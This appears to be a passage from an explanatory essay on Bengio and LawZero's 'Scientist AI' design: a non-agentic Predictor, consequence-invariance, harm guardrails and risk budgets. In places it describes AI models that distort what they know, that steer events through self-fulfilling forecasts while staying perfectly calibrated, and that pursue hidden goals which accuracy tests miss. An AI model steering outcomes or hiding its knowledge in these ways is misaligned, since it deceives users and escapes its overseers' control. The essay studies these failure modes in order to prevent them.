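A model that repeated whatever it read most often would recommend the tea in every row but the first, and would become more confident with every copy. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model trained on that text would also say the Earth is flat unless its developers corrected it afterwards, and each repetition would make it harder to correct. With contextualized data, the repetition would mainly improve the Predictor's understanding of the people who write such things.

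Real language models do more than repeat what most people say. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that they already represent what is true internally, because that helps them predict text, and then distort it in their answers. Bengio agreed completely, but complained that users have no way to ask for that information directly. Users can only ask an ordinary model what some kind of person would say. The Predictor would have learned to separate statements of fact from statements about what people say, so users could ask it about the facts directly.

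### How the Explainer would help

The tea example assumed that the Predictor had information about whether the sites had copied each other. Usually it would not, so a trained network called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that could help explain a query, such as "the other four sites copied the first". The Predictor then works out how probable each proposal is and what would follow if it were true.

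Suppose that before reading the sites, the Predictor thought copying as likely as not. Five matching claims are what one would expect from copying, and rather a coincidence otherwise, so the probability of copying rises to about 0.91. The final answer is the average of the two cases:

0.91 × 0.23 + 0.09 × 0.94 ≈ 0.29

The Predictor could also have answered directly, in one pass through the network. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and they compare going through the Explainer to his slower System 2. For a hard question, the Explainer would propose several sets of statements, and the system would average the Predictor's answers under each set. The proposed statements could form a chain, like the steps of a proof. A mathematician can be much more confident in a conjecture after seeing a good proof sketch.

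Today's reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, but a step can sound convincing without supporting the conclusion. In Bengio's design, each step has a probability, and the AI calculates its answer from those probabilities. Users could read the steps and question any of them.

The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks whatever it proposes. But the Predictor can't check a proposal that the Explainer never makes. This wouldn't matter if the Predictor were perfect, because the average would be the same whichever statements the Explainer chose. With an imperfect Predictor, a missing explanation can make the answer badly wrong. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where you can't be sure you have found them all until you have visited every spot. They proposed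 starting the system with every theory that human scientists have published, so that it would at least not overlook those.

### What the accuracy argument proves

Bengio and colleagues worry most about a Predictor that is confident when it has no right to be. They call the absence of this fault epistemic caution. To define it, they pick a small number ρ (rho). With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. In general, a failure means that

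Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P<sub>n</sub> < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P<sub>n</sub> > ρ

A Predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of questions on which it fails shrinks towards zero as training continues, whatever the value of ρ.

A short proof shows that enough training would make failures at ρ = 0.1 vanishingly rare among the questions that users ask. Every such failure involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior, and the proof assumes that gaps of any given size become vanishingly rare among those questions with enough training.

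The logic is sound, but the proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that training would bring a real network close to the posterior, so it should not reassure anyone who doubts that. The result also covers only typical questions, and a few unusual ones could still get overconfident answers. Bengio and colleagues compare these to well-established theories that failed when experiments reached untested conditions. Someone deliberately searching for the Predictor's blind spots would ask unusual questions, and the paper does not address such attacks.

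This kind of caution is also measured against the posterior, not the truth. If all five tea sites were independent and no trial had been run, a Predictor that answered 94% would be honest even if the tea were useless.

A Predictor may be uncertain because it lacks computing power, even when it has all the evidence it needs. For example, arithmetic determines whether a particular 500-digit number is prime, so the posterior probability is either 0 or 1, but a network that can't do the calculation should give a probability in between. Bengio says the system would also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that it could decline questions it was likely to answer unreliably.

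Getting from caution to accuracy requires more assumptions. One is that the data are informative, meaning that as records accumulate, they reveal everything about the world's causal structure that observation could reveal. Another is that the prior allows at least one correct causal model. This seems reasonable in principle, because the prior covers every computer program, but a correct model may be useless in practice. The equations of quantum physics describe a large molecule, but nobody can solve them for one, so chemists use rougher theories. The 2025 paper acknowledges this problem, and the system is expected to rely on such approximations too.

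This design depends most on the assumption that the AI will come to favor factual explanations of what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually come before statements about them, as when people say it is raining because it is. A single fact can also explain what thousands of people say in many languages, so a theory that includes the fact is shorter than one that accounts for each remark separately. Facts also constrain one another in a way that remarks do not. The tea can't both work and not work, but accurate records can show one person saying it works and another saying it doesn't.

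This argument is convincing for rain but weaker for rumours and political slogans, which people often repeat because their friends do. In those cases, the best explanation for what people say is that they heard it from others, so the probability that it is true should change little. That would be the right outcome, provided the Predictor could distinguish the two kinds of case. Bengio and colleagues say openly that they have not proved this and treat it as a premise to test. They also assume that the network will understand ordinary language well enough to interpret a question as its author meant it. The paper reserves the word "proposition" for what follows strictly from its definitions, and calls the statement that the whole system is accurate a "claim".

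### Moral claims

Philosophers disagree about whether some sentences that look like claims about the world, such as "Torture is wrong", can be true or false. A system built on true-or-false statements might seem to take sides in that dispute.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI need only record who said what. People can agree that a particular person said torture is wrong, whatever they think about the nature of morality. The accuracy argument covers only claims that are either true or false, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the AI would converge on moral truth, even if moral truth exists.

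Their reply works for the records but less well for the compulsory latent variable. If the software treats "torture is wrong" as a claim about the world, the Explainer has to include it as a statement that might be true, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. If the software treats it as a preference, like a favourite colour, there is no such statement. Someone has to choose between the two, and either choice means taking a side on whether moral claims are claims about the world.

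The drawback may be small in practice. LawZero says the Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle without caring about the principle itself. Users could also ask how many people would object to the action. Both questions can be answered without settling what morality is.

### Fields with few facts

Proofs and measurements for the factual records are plentiful in mathematics and physics but much scarcer in history or psychology, and there may be none for a question such as what somebody really wanted. A network that had seen the factual form almost entirely in the sciences might not handle it correctly elsewhere.

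Bengio's main answer is the compulsory latent variable. Because every claim is paired with its own "X is true" variable, the network would be trained to estimate truth in every field people write about, including fields with no verified facts. He also relies on language being compositional, so that someone who understands "the general was tired" and "the king was lying" can understand "the general was lying" without having seen it before.

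Practice without an answer key has limits. In the tea example, the result depended on how often such sites make the claim when it is false. If that probability were 0.7 rather than 0.3, five independent sites would raise the claim's probability to only 0.18, not 0.94. For health claims, the Predictor could learn the right figure from the many claims that trials later settled. For claims about a dead king's motives, it would have to use a figure from another field, on the assumption that courtiers are about as reliable as, say, witnesses in court.

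An honest Predictor would average over the possible figures and give an uncertain answer. So in these fields, uninformative answers may be a greater danger to users than misleading ones. Bengio and colleagues list the spread of factual language into such fields among the things developers would have to test.

### Learning causes without experimenting

Suppose people who drink the tea have lower blood pressure than people who don't. The tea may be lowering it, or calm people may tend to have low blood pressure and like tea. Records of who drinks what will fit both explanations, however many are collected. A trial that assigns the tea by coin toss can tell the two explanations apart, but someone has to run it, and the Predictor does not act. Wiblin raised the long-standing worry that such a system would be less intelligent than one that could experiment.

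The objection is right that passive observation often can't settle what causes what. But the Predictor's data would also include results from the many trials researchers have run, and it could learn from these without running any itself. It could also use the order of events, since Bengio and colleagues exclude causal models in which an effect comes before its cause. If two theories still fit the data, the posterior would divide its probability between them.

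The Predictor could then help people choose the next experiment. Scientists use a quantity called information gain, which is how much they can expect a result to reduce their uncertainty. Another survey of tea drinkers would provide almost none, because both theories predict the same result, while the coin-toss trial would provide a lot. Bengio says a good predictor of probabilities can be turned into an estimator of information gain. People, or ordinary software outside the Predictor, would run the experiment, and its results would go into the data for a later round of training.

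Wiblin also asked about practical skill, saying that models a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page without much extra training. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next.

So a system could learn causes without acting, but it would probably learn some of them more slowly. A system that experiments can test exactly what it is uncertain about, while the Predictor would depend on someone else to run those tests.

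### Getting at what the network knows

Suppose a network has become so good at predicting medical data that it has, in effect, detected that a drug company faked a trial. If its developers trained it to write what people write, then when someone asks whether the drug works, it may answer as a person who trusted the trial would, even though it contains the information that the trial was faked.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Better calibration alone would not solve it. Bengio and his co-authors noted in 2025 that a network's predictions of what people will say could be perfectly calibrated and still repeat people's falsehoods. Developers also can't train the network on the right answers to the questions that matter most, because they don't know those answers.

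Asking questions in factual form is meant to avoid this problem. Usually, a network's knowledge sits in unnamed internal variables, and researchers have to work out where to look. The Predictor's latent variables are English sentences, so a user can ask about any of them by writing it down. During training, the system also uses the Explainer's statements to calculate its predictions, so a plausible story that did not support the answer would create inconsistencies and raise the training loss.

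Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem. A network could still hold information in a form that no sentence captures, and nothing in the design would reveal it.

The factual form might also come to mean "the people who prepared the data would have certified this as a fact" instead of "this is true". The two meanings agree wherever those people were right. Bengio and colleagues argue that any such hidden meaning would make the network's account of the world longer and less coherent, so training should discourage it. That is plausible, since the network has to represent the facts anyway to explain the data. But it also has to represent what experts think, and it might base its answers on that instead.

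The authors suggest asking about the same claim in both forms and checking that the answers survive paraphrase and translation. These tests would catch a network that confused facts with what people say, but would be much less likely to catch one that reported expert opinion as fact, because the two differ only where the experts are wrong. To find those cases, testers would need past expert errors that have since been discovered, and a network trained only on text written before the discovery.

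## What would stop the system from steering events through its predictions?

A Predictor that reports exactly what it has learned could still do harm if its reports change what happens. Suppose a newspaper asks an AI how likely a bank is to suffer a run, in which frightened customers all try to withdraw their money at once. If the newspaper publishes a 10% chance, most customers stay calm and the chance is 10%, but if it publishes 98%, they panic and the chance is 98%. Both forecasts are consistent, meaning each is still correct after people have read it.

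They don't get the same marks, though. Developers often score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Lower is better, and the expected losses here are:

publishing 10%: −(0.10 × ln 0.10 + 0.90 × ln 0.90) ≈ 0.325

publishing 98%: −(0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02) ≈ 0.098

The 98% forecast scores better because the outcome is more certain. Developers who train a forecaster on the outcomes of its own forecasts therefore push it towards causing the run, even if they reward only accuracy. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup, who can predict his team's result very reliably by forecasting a defeat and then throwing the game.

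The bank run example is adapted from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which gives a formula for how the chance of a run depends on the published forecast. Under that formula, the consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the log loss for each, and for one forecast that isn't consistent.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected log loss |
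|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

The forecast that scores best is about 97%, even though it is inaccurate and publishing it makes a run very likely. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a consistent one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

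A better scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast very close to a consistent one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. But those rules still give some consistent forecasts higher scores than others, and no rule can do the same for three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) showed that ordinary scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed rules that discourage it in a model with audits, such as a subpoena of the forecaster's documents. An audit might expose a forecaster who publishes 97% while expecting 94%, but it would be much less useful when the published forecast matches what the forecaster expects, such as when both are 98%.

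People may also act on an unwelcome forecast in ways that help it come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of the risks of using AI models as predictors, gives the example of share prices. Shareholders may all want the price to rise, but each does better by selling after learning that it will fall, and their selling pushes it down. The study also warns that a system seeking accuracy would favour predictable worlds, which could include worlds where people have died, because living people are harder to predict.

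### Oracles in boxes

Researchers worried about this well before ChatGPT. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discussed how to control and use an "oracle AI", which only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues count the paper among attempts to contain a superintelligence once it exists. Containment limits what a system can do, but an oracle is useful only if somebody reads its answers, and those answers can influence events, just as a single published number started the bank run.

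One later idea was to ask the oracle what would happen if its answer had no influence, for example because nobody read it. This removes the incentive to choose an answer for its effects. But the forecast may be wrong once people read it, and people mostly want forecasts so they can act on them.

Bengio and colleagues also want to cut the link between an answer and its effects, but they would do it during training, so that the system is unlikely to develop preferences. Fornasiere and colleagues explain this aim using three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only show a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is the tendency to favour one outcome over another when all else is equal, as a chess engine favours winning.

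A system can be only slightly goal-directed in this sense. A program that learns to sort pictures from straightforward observations isn't goal-directed, but it would be slightly so if its makers counted every mistake about cats twice.

Removing any one pillar greatly reduces the danger. A highly intelligent system that can't act can't affect the world, and one with no goals has no reason to push the world in any particular direction. LawZero wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible. A Predictor that banks and governments relied on would have a lot of influence even if it could only output numbers, so limiting affordances is probably the weaker protection, and the plan depends mostly on the system having no goals.

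### Training without a stake in the result

The main remedy is to train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, which its answers cannot change. Bengio and colleagues ban any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. The ban includes consequences that developers only predict or hope for, so it also rules out training the Predictor on how a simulated public responds to its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this "the heart of the safety case".

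The Predictor may still forecast consequences. It can learn from past bank runs how customers react to headlines. Training would penalise it for getting their reaction wrong, but never because the reaction was bad.

But *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a fixed dataset doesn't determine how the system will behave after release. Training neither encourages nor discourages a model from taking its influence into account, because its predictions never affected the data it learned from, and the data contain no cases where they should have had an effect and didn't. The data do include many people considering the effects of their own forecasts, so a model might learn to do the same and start looking for self-fulfilling forecasts.

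Bengio and colleagues deal with this by including the published forecast in the question the Predictor answers. They treat the forecast as an intervention, which in causal modelling means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. If a careful analyst publishes a 98% chance of a bank run, that is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. Customers may also panic if a computer glitch changes the published figure to 98%, but that figure is not evidence about the bank's accounts. The Predictor has to treat its own published answers like the altered figure, as something that can change the future but is not evidence about the past.

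Developers would ask the Predictor how likely a run would be if the published figure were 10%, and then if it were 98%. Each question has one right answer given the data, so the Predictor never has to choose a figure that would make itself true. Unlike the older idea of an oracle whose forecasts nobody reads, it can also predict what would happen when people read the forecast.

But the system has to answer such questions accurately, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this is still an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests creating small artificial situations where a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the data. Lessons from these toy cases may not carry over to a financial panic.

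There is another possible leak. The Predictor's forecasts depend on its beliefs about the past, and training might distort those beliefs to make the forecasts easier. For example, the network might find it easier to produce a coherent set of forecasts if it assumed that the bank had been insolvent all along. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training score in two:

J(Q) = J<sub>past</sub>(Q<sub>past</sub>; D<sub>n</sub>) + J<sub>future</sub>(Q<sub>future</sub>; sg(Q<sub>past</sub>))

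Q<sub>past</sub> stands for the Predictor's answers about the records and what caused them, and Q<sub>future</sub> for its answers about what happens later. "sg" means stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a fixed number when calculating how to adjust the network. Through the past half of the score, the Predictor learns beliefs from the data. The future half applies those beliefs to later events, and errors there don't directly cause training to revise them. This relies on the design's assumption that the same causal laws hold in the past and the future.

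A stop-gradient is standard and easy to add. But if the same network produces both forecasts and answers about the past, an adjustment that improves the forecasts may also change the answers about the past, so developers would have to check for this.

### Who picks the forecast?

Something still has to decide which number to publish. For a question y in context x, a forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q))

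Here "do" marks an intervention. The equation means that the Predictor still gives the answer q after accounting for the effect of publishing q. When several forecasts satisfy the equation, as with the bank, the scaffold chooses among them. The scaffold is ordinary code outside the network, and its rules must be explicit and open to audit.

One permitted rule is to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another, choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. Both rules give 10% when the choice is between 10% and 98%, but they can give different results for the three consistent forecasts in the table. If committing least means staying closest to 50%, the system would publish 60% under that rule and so bring about a 60% chance of a run. Under the rule about harm, it would publish 10%.

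A scaffold that always picks the safest forecast is also steering events. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the steering happens in code that people can read, under a rule that somebody chose. That is an improvement on a hidden goal, but it gives whoever writes the rule the power to decide which outcomes count as harmful. People would disagree about which election result is harmful, even though most would agree that a bank run is.

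Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam above 50%. The chance is 10% if they avoid the road and 90% if they don't, so any figure the app publishes will be wrong. In such cases the scaffold can publish the figure that comes closest, which here is 50%, still 40 percentage points too low. A driver might be better off knowing both probabilities and when each applies.

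### Relabelling the future

The ban concerns what developers put into training. Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance as a mathematical property, in terms of relabelling possible futures.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next week, and we swap the labels "heads" and "tails" in every possible future. The past stays the same and the two results are equally likely, so a predictor with no stake in the toss should give the same answers after the swap. A predictor that gives heads a 60% chance fails this test, because after the swap it would give heads a 40% chance.

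In general, let σ (sigma) be a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and never changes the prior probability of anything. Write σy for the statement that y becomes after relabelling. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

whenever both are questions that the Predictor can take. Let σQ be the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one. A training score is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q), so that relabelling never changes the marks. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is exactly as likely to update σQ to σQ′ as to update Q to Q′. The definition fits LawZero's account of goal-directedness, since a system with a goal favours one outcome over another when all else is equal.

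Most swaps don't qualify. Exchanging "the bank fails" with "the bank survives" isn't enough, because a relabelling has to preserve the logic of the whole world, including what happens to the bank's staff and borrowers. The two outcomes would also have to be equally likely.

The posterior, which is the Predictor's training target, always has the property:

P<sub>n</sub>(σy | σx) = P<sub>0</sub>(σy and σx and D<sub>n</sub>) / P<sub>0</sub>(σx and D<sub>n</sub>)

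= P<sub>0</sub>(y and x and D<sub>n</sub>) / P<sub>0</sub>(x and D<sub>n</sub>) = P<sub>n</sub>(y | x)

The first line is the definition of a conditional probability. The dataset D<sub>n</sub> belongs to the past, so relabelling doesn't affect it, and the top and bottom of the first fraction are relabelled versions of the top and bottom of the second. Relabelling preserves prior probabilities, so the two fractions are equal.

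A useless predictor that answers 50% to every question also has the property, so having it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A half-trained network will almost certainly lack the property because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it of the training process and the score, not of every Predictor produced during training.

### A random walk that follows the forecast

The main example is a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, the Predictor publishes the chance that the marker will go right. Any figure it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the real chance, so every forecast in that range is correct.

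A Predictor with a hidden goal of getting the marker to +5 could publish 75% whenever the marker is left of +5 and 25% whenever it is right of +5. The marker would drift to +5 and hover around it, and anyone who checked the forecasts would find them perfectly calibrated. So testing a system's accuracy can't detect this kind of steering.

Consequence-invariance does rule it out. Swapping left and right everywhere is a permitted relabelling here, provided that the prior treats all possible published forecasts evenly. Let b(z) be the published chance of a step to the right from position z, minus one half. Then an invariant Predictor must satisfy

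b(−z) = −b(z)

In particular, b(0) must be 0. The steering Predictor has b(3) = 0.25, so it would need b(−3) = −0.25 to be invariant. But it also pushes the marker right from −3, so its b(−3) is 0.25. An invariant Predictor can push the marker towards +5 from one position only if it pushes equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image position.

The paper states two limits. A Predictor that pushes the marker back to 0 from both sides passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. In a second version of the example, the marker is on a ring and is moved by a random amount after the Predictor's release, so no position is special and an invariant Predictor can't drive the marker towards any particular one. The protection also depends on how many relabellings turn the outcome in question into a separate one that the Predictor's questions can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this caveat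 critical but do not analyse it.

The caveat about relabellings seems very important for real harms. A bank failure has no natural mirror image. Someone could construct one by swapping the random influences that would lead to a failure with an equally likely set that would not. But no ordinary sentence would describe the resulting jumble of unrelated circumstances, and the definition places no condition on questions the Predictor can't take. An AI avoiding shutdown is more like the bank failure than like a coin toss. The definition makes it much clearer what having no stake in the future would mean, but it may place few restrictions on a system where people most want them.

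### Where the ban and the formal property come apart

An auditor could check much of the ban by reading the training code. The formal property is harder to verify, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it is difficult to test from a system's answers.

They argue that a score that rewards a Predictor for bringing about a preferred future would break the formal property as well as the ban. Suppose two Predictors are equally good at predicting, and the score favours one only because its answers lead to an outcome the developers like. If the two outcomes swapped places, the score would favour the other Predictor, but under the formal property a swap can't change any scores. The researchers present this as an argument about a standard type of violation, not as a proof covering every case.

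Obeying the ban doesn't guarantee the formal property. Training could contain no reward for consequences and still treat two mirror-image futures differently, perhaps because one is easier to put into words or comes up in more of the training questions. Such a difference would often be harmless. A particular relabelling could also fail to reveal a violation of the ban. For instance, a reward for keeping the marker near 0 would break the ban, but swapping left and right would not reveal it.

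Bengio and colleagues have not shown that their split score with a stop-gradient satisfies the formal property, and they leave the exact relationship to future work. Developers would therefore have to rely mainly on the ban. The ban removes the direct pressure to steer, but a goal might still arise by accident inside the network. The 2026 safety theorem concerns that possibility.

### Retraining after release

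A Predictor must learn about recent events to stay up to date, but those events will include the effects of its earlier answers. Suppose one version publishes a 98% chance that the bank will collapse, the bank collapses, and the developers train a new version on data that include the collapse. This looks like the feedback that the ban was supposed to remove.

Bengio and colleagues allow it only if the new records enter a larger dataset, as ordinary observations, for a separate training run. The new version then has to explain the collapse, including the forecast's part in it. Neither version is rewarded for having caused the collapse. The old version would gain nothing in its own training by trying to influence what its successor learns, and it keeps no memory between questions to help it carry out a plan.

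Work by Oesterheld and colleagues partly supports this answer. They considered a forecaster that repeatedly updates its forecast to match what happened after the last one, without considering how the new forecast will change events. Under suitable conditions, it settles on a consistent forecast without seeking out the most predictable one. Which forecast it settles on depends on where it starts. Under their bank formula, publishing 50% leads to a real chance of about 48%, publishing 48% leads to 45%, and so on down to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the chance rises to 72%, then 74%, and eventually approaches 90%.

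Simple retraining could therefore bring a bank close to collapse even though no part of the system had that goal. The ban does not prevent this, because it targets goals. Preventing it would require asking the questions about interventions. A Predictor that had learned how customers respond could then give the scaffold 10% as another consistent forecast.

Choosing between versions is riskier than retraining. Suppose a company supplies different versions to different newspapers and keeps whichever has the better record. A version that publishes a 98% chance of a bank run and causes one will have a lower loss than a version that publishes 10% and doesn't, so the company will keep the first. It would then have selected for steering, even without knowing how that version got its better record. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the ban to these choices too. Developers may compare versions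 only on fixed data, not on how well their forecasts turned out after release.

This rule has a major drawback, because most people judge forecasters by their record on real events. Developers could still test a Predictor on past events that were missing from its training data. They might also keep forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, so that the forecasts can't affect it, although the paper mentions only fixed data.

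Commercial pressure would be harder to keep out. If customers abandon a version whose answers they dislike, and its developers design the next one to win them back, the consequences of the system's answers will shape it even if the training code complies with the ban. This pressure is far weaker than reinforcement learning. Picking the best of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information, while reinforcement learning can adjust a network after every batch. Three bits could not specify an elaborate plan, but they might be enough to favour a simple bias, such as a habit of making alarming or comforting forecasts.

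The paper's guarantees also apply to only one Predictor at a time. If several banks used Predictors that took account of one another's published forecasts, each Predictor's forecast would affect what the others had to predict. Bengio and colleagues leave that case to future work.

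## How would an honest predictor be used to block harm and, later, to act?

A Predictor with no stake in the effects of its answers would help a poisoner as readily as a pharmacist. LawZero acknowledges that its training keeps the Predictor from being sycophantic or scheming but doesn't make it benevolent. The scaffold therefore has to block harmful answers, using the Predictor's forecasts to decide what to release.

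### The guardrail rule

In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold uses the same network to estimate how likely a harmful event is if the user receives the figure and if the user receives nothing. The designers have specified in advance which events count as harmful. The estimated chance of harm if the user receives the figure is 30%, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

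LawZero gives no figure for the chance of harm if the scaffold withholds the answer, so let us assume 1%. Bengio and colleagues compare the two chances in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The rise caused by releasing the answer is

logit P(harm | answer released) − logit P(harm | answer withheld)

= ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75

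The scaffold withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold, α. A rise of 3.75 means releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, presumably more than any sensible threshold would allow.

The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the AI answers with the probability if it stays silent, so it doesn't refuse every question on a grim subject. If a journalist asks how many people a war is likely to kill next month, harm is very probable, but answering will hardly change that probability.

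Log-odds also make the rule very strict about rare events. An answer that raised the chance of a pandemic from one in a million to two in a million would raise the log-odds by 0.69. One that raised the chance of a riot from 50% to 60% would raise them by only 0.41, although it would add 100,000 times as much probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second. Most people would want to be stricter about pandemics than riots, but log-odds make the rule this strict about any rare event, however minor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the acceptable risk should depend on the kind of harm, which suggests a separate threshold for each kind.

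The guardrail gives the system as a whole the goal of avoiding harm. Bengio acknowledged this in the interview, calling the decision to release or withhold an "agentic choice". He and his colleagues accept this, as they do the choice between consistent forecasts, because the rule is in the scaffold, where people can audit it, and is not used to train the Predictor.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

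The designers define harm in ordinary language. Some other proposals for AI that is safe by design require a mathematical definition of harm, which Bengio considers essentially impossible to write for anything involving people and society. In his design, the Predictor estimates what the designers' words mean and accounts for its uncertainty.

Suppose the designers forbid "serious injury to the user". The Predictor assigns a 90% probability to this meaning physical injury only, and 10% to it including psychological injury as well. If the system releases a certain answer, the chance of serious injury is 1% on the narrow reading and 40% on the broad one. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 4.9%. If the chance without the answer is 1% on either reading, releasing it raises the log-odds of serious injury by about 1.6. On the narrow reading alone, the log-odds would not rise, so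 doubt about the wording is a reason to withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know what the definition should be. They call the choice important and very difficult, and add that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. Nothing in the Predictor's training rewards it for finding gaps in the definition, so this is a good answer for a system that only makes predictions.

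Bengio says society should decide how much risk to accept, but nothing in the design ensures that it will. The company running the scaffold will choose the risk threshold unless the law requires otherwise.

Fornasiere and colleagues would also restrict access. They think a public version might need only two constraints on users. Users could ask questions only in the factual form, and they could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out those questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

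### When doing nothing is dangerous

The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which is usually reasonable for a system that answers questions. But Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding carries its own risk, and that a system that takes actions needs a cautious default to fall back on.

Fornasiere and colleagues say the guardrail could, for example, prevent a car from hitting a child. Suppose the chance of an injury is 50% if the car carries on, 30% if it swerves onto the pavement and 5% if it brakes. If the default is to carry on, swerving lowers the log-odds of an injury by 0.85, so the guardrail would allow it. If the default is to brake, swerving raises them by 2.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it. Braking is an obvious default for a car, but an agent that runs a power grid or treats patients may have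 no default that everyone would call safe.

The rule also leaves out benefits. *AI Safety* (2026), which describes Scientist AI as one layer of a wider safety system, has the Predictor estimate an action's likely benefits as well as its harms. Its example is an agent that proposes to install a software patch, which could break things but could also close a security hole. Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, closing the hole would count in the patch's favour only if the designers' definition of harm included break-ins.

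### How small risks add up

Suppose the system releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, and suppose that the rises simply add up. The first answer moves a 1% risk to about 1.05%, which hardly anyone would object to. After all 100, the log-odds are

−4.60 + 100 × 0.05 = 0.40

which is a probability of about 60%. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would have passed every one of those answers, and a popular AI service gives far more than 100 answers a day.

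Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A<sub>safe</sub>, on the rise caused by the whole deployment compared with a system that never answers anything. The guardrail doesn't enforce this limit, so even with a perfect Predictor, developers would have to check or assume that the released answers stay within it. The researchers suggest treating it as a budget, either by giving every release the same small allowance or by keeping a running total.

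Equal allowances shrink quickly as the number of answers grows. To keep a 1% risk from rising above 2%, the total rise must stay below about 0.70. Split among 100 answers, that is 0.007 each, so the Predictor would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 1.007% risk. With a million answers, the differences would be far too small for any forecaster to detect. A running total seems more practical, since most answers have nothing to do with the harm in question and would use up none of the allowance. But an effect too small to measure isn't necessarily zero, and the allowance can run out. The system would then have to stop answering the riskier questions, or somebody would have to approve more risk.

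Real effects won't simply add up either. When two people ask the same question, the second answer may add little, while other answers may matter more in combination than separately. The scaffold can include earlier questions in the context so that the Predictor can take them into account. Bengio and colleagues leave the rule connecting individual releases to the total for later work.

### An earlier guardrail with a guarantee

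The 2026 guardrail relies on the Predictor's best estimate of harm, which averages over all the theories that fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for something stronger, an upper limit on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is correct.

They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories about the world, all of which fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the others can outweigh the member who is right. Acting on the most pessimistic forecast would always be safe, but a large enough committee will include someone who expects disaster from anything. Their solution is to use the most pessimistic forecast among members whose theories are still plausible.

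Take three theories, with invented numbers:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is 5.2%. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. This ratio is 30/90, or 0.33, for B and 10/100, or 0.1, for C. With a cut-off of 0.2, the guardrail keeps A and B, and its upper limit is 2%. With a cut-off of 0.05, it also keeps C, and the limit rises to 40%.

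The guarantee holds because evidence rarely counts heavily against a true theory. For any small number δ (delta), the chance that a true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if the cut-off is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guardrail never drops the true theory and that the true chance of harm never exceeds the limit. This holds even if the source of the data changes over time.

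If the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, the guardrail can use only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. In the table that is C, with 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. But this limit becomes reliable only after enough data, and the proof doesn't establish how much is enough.

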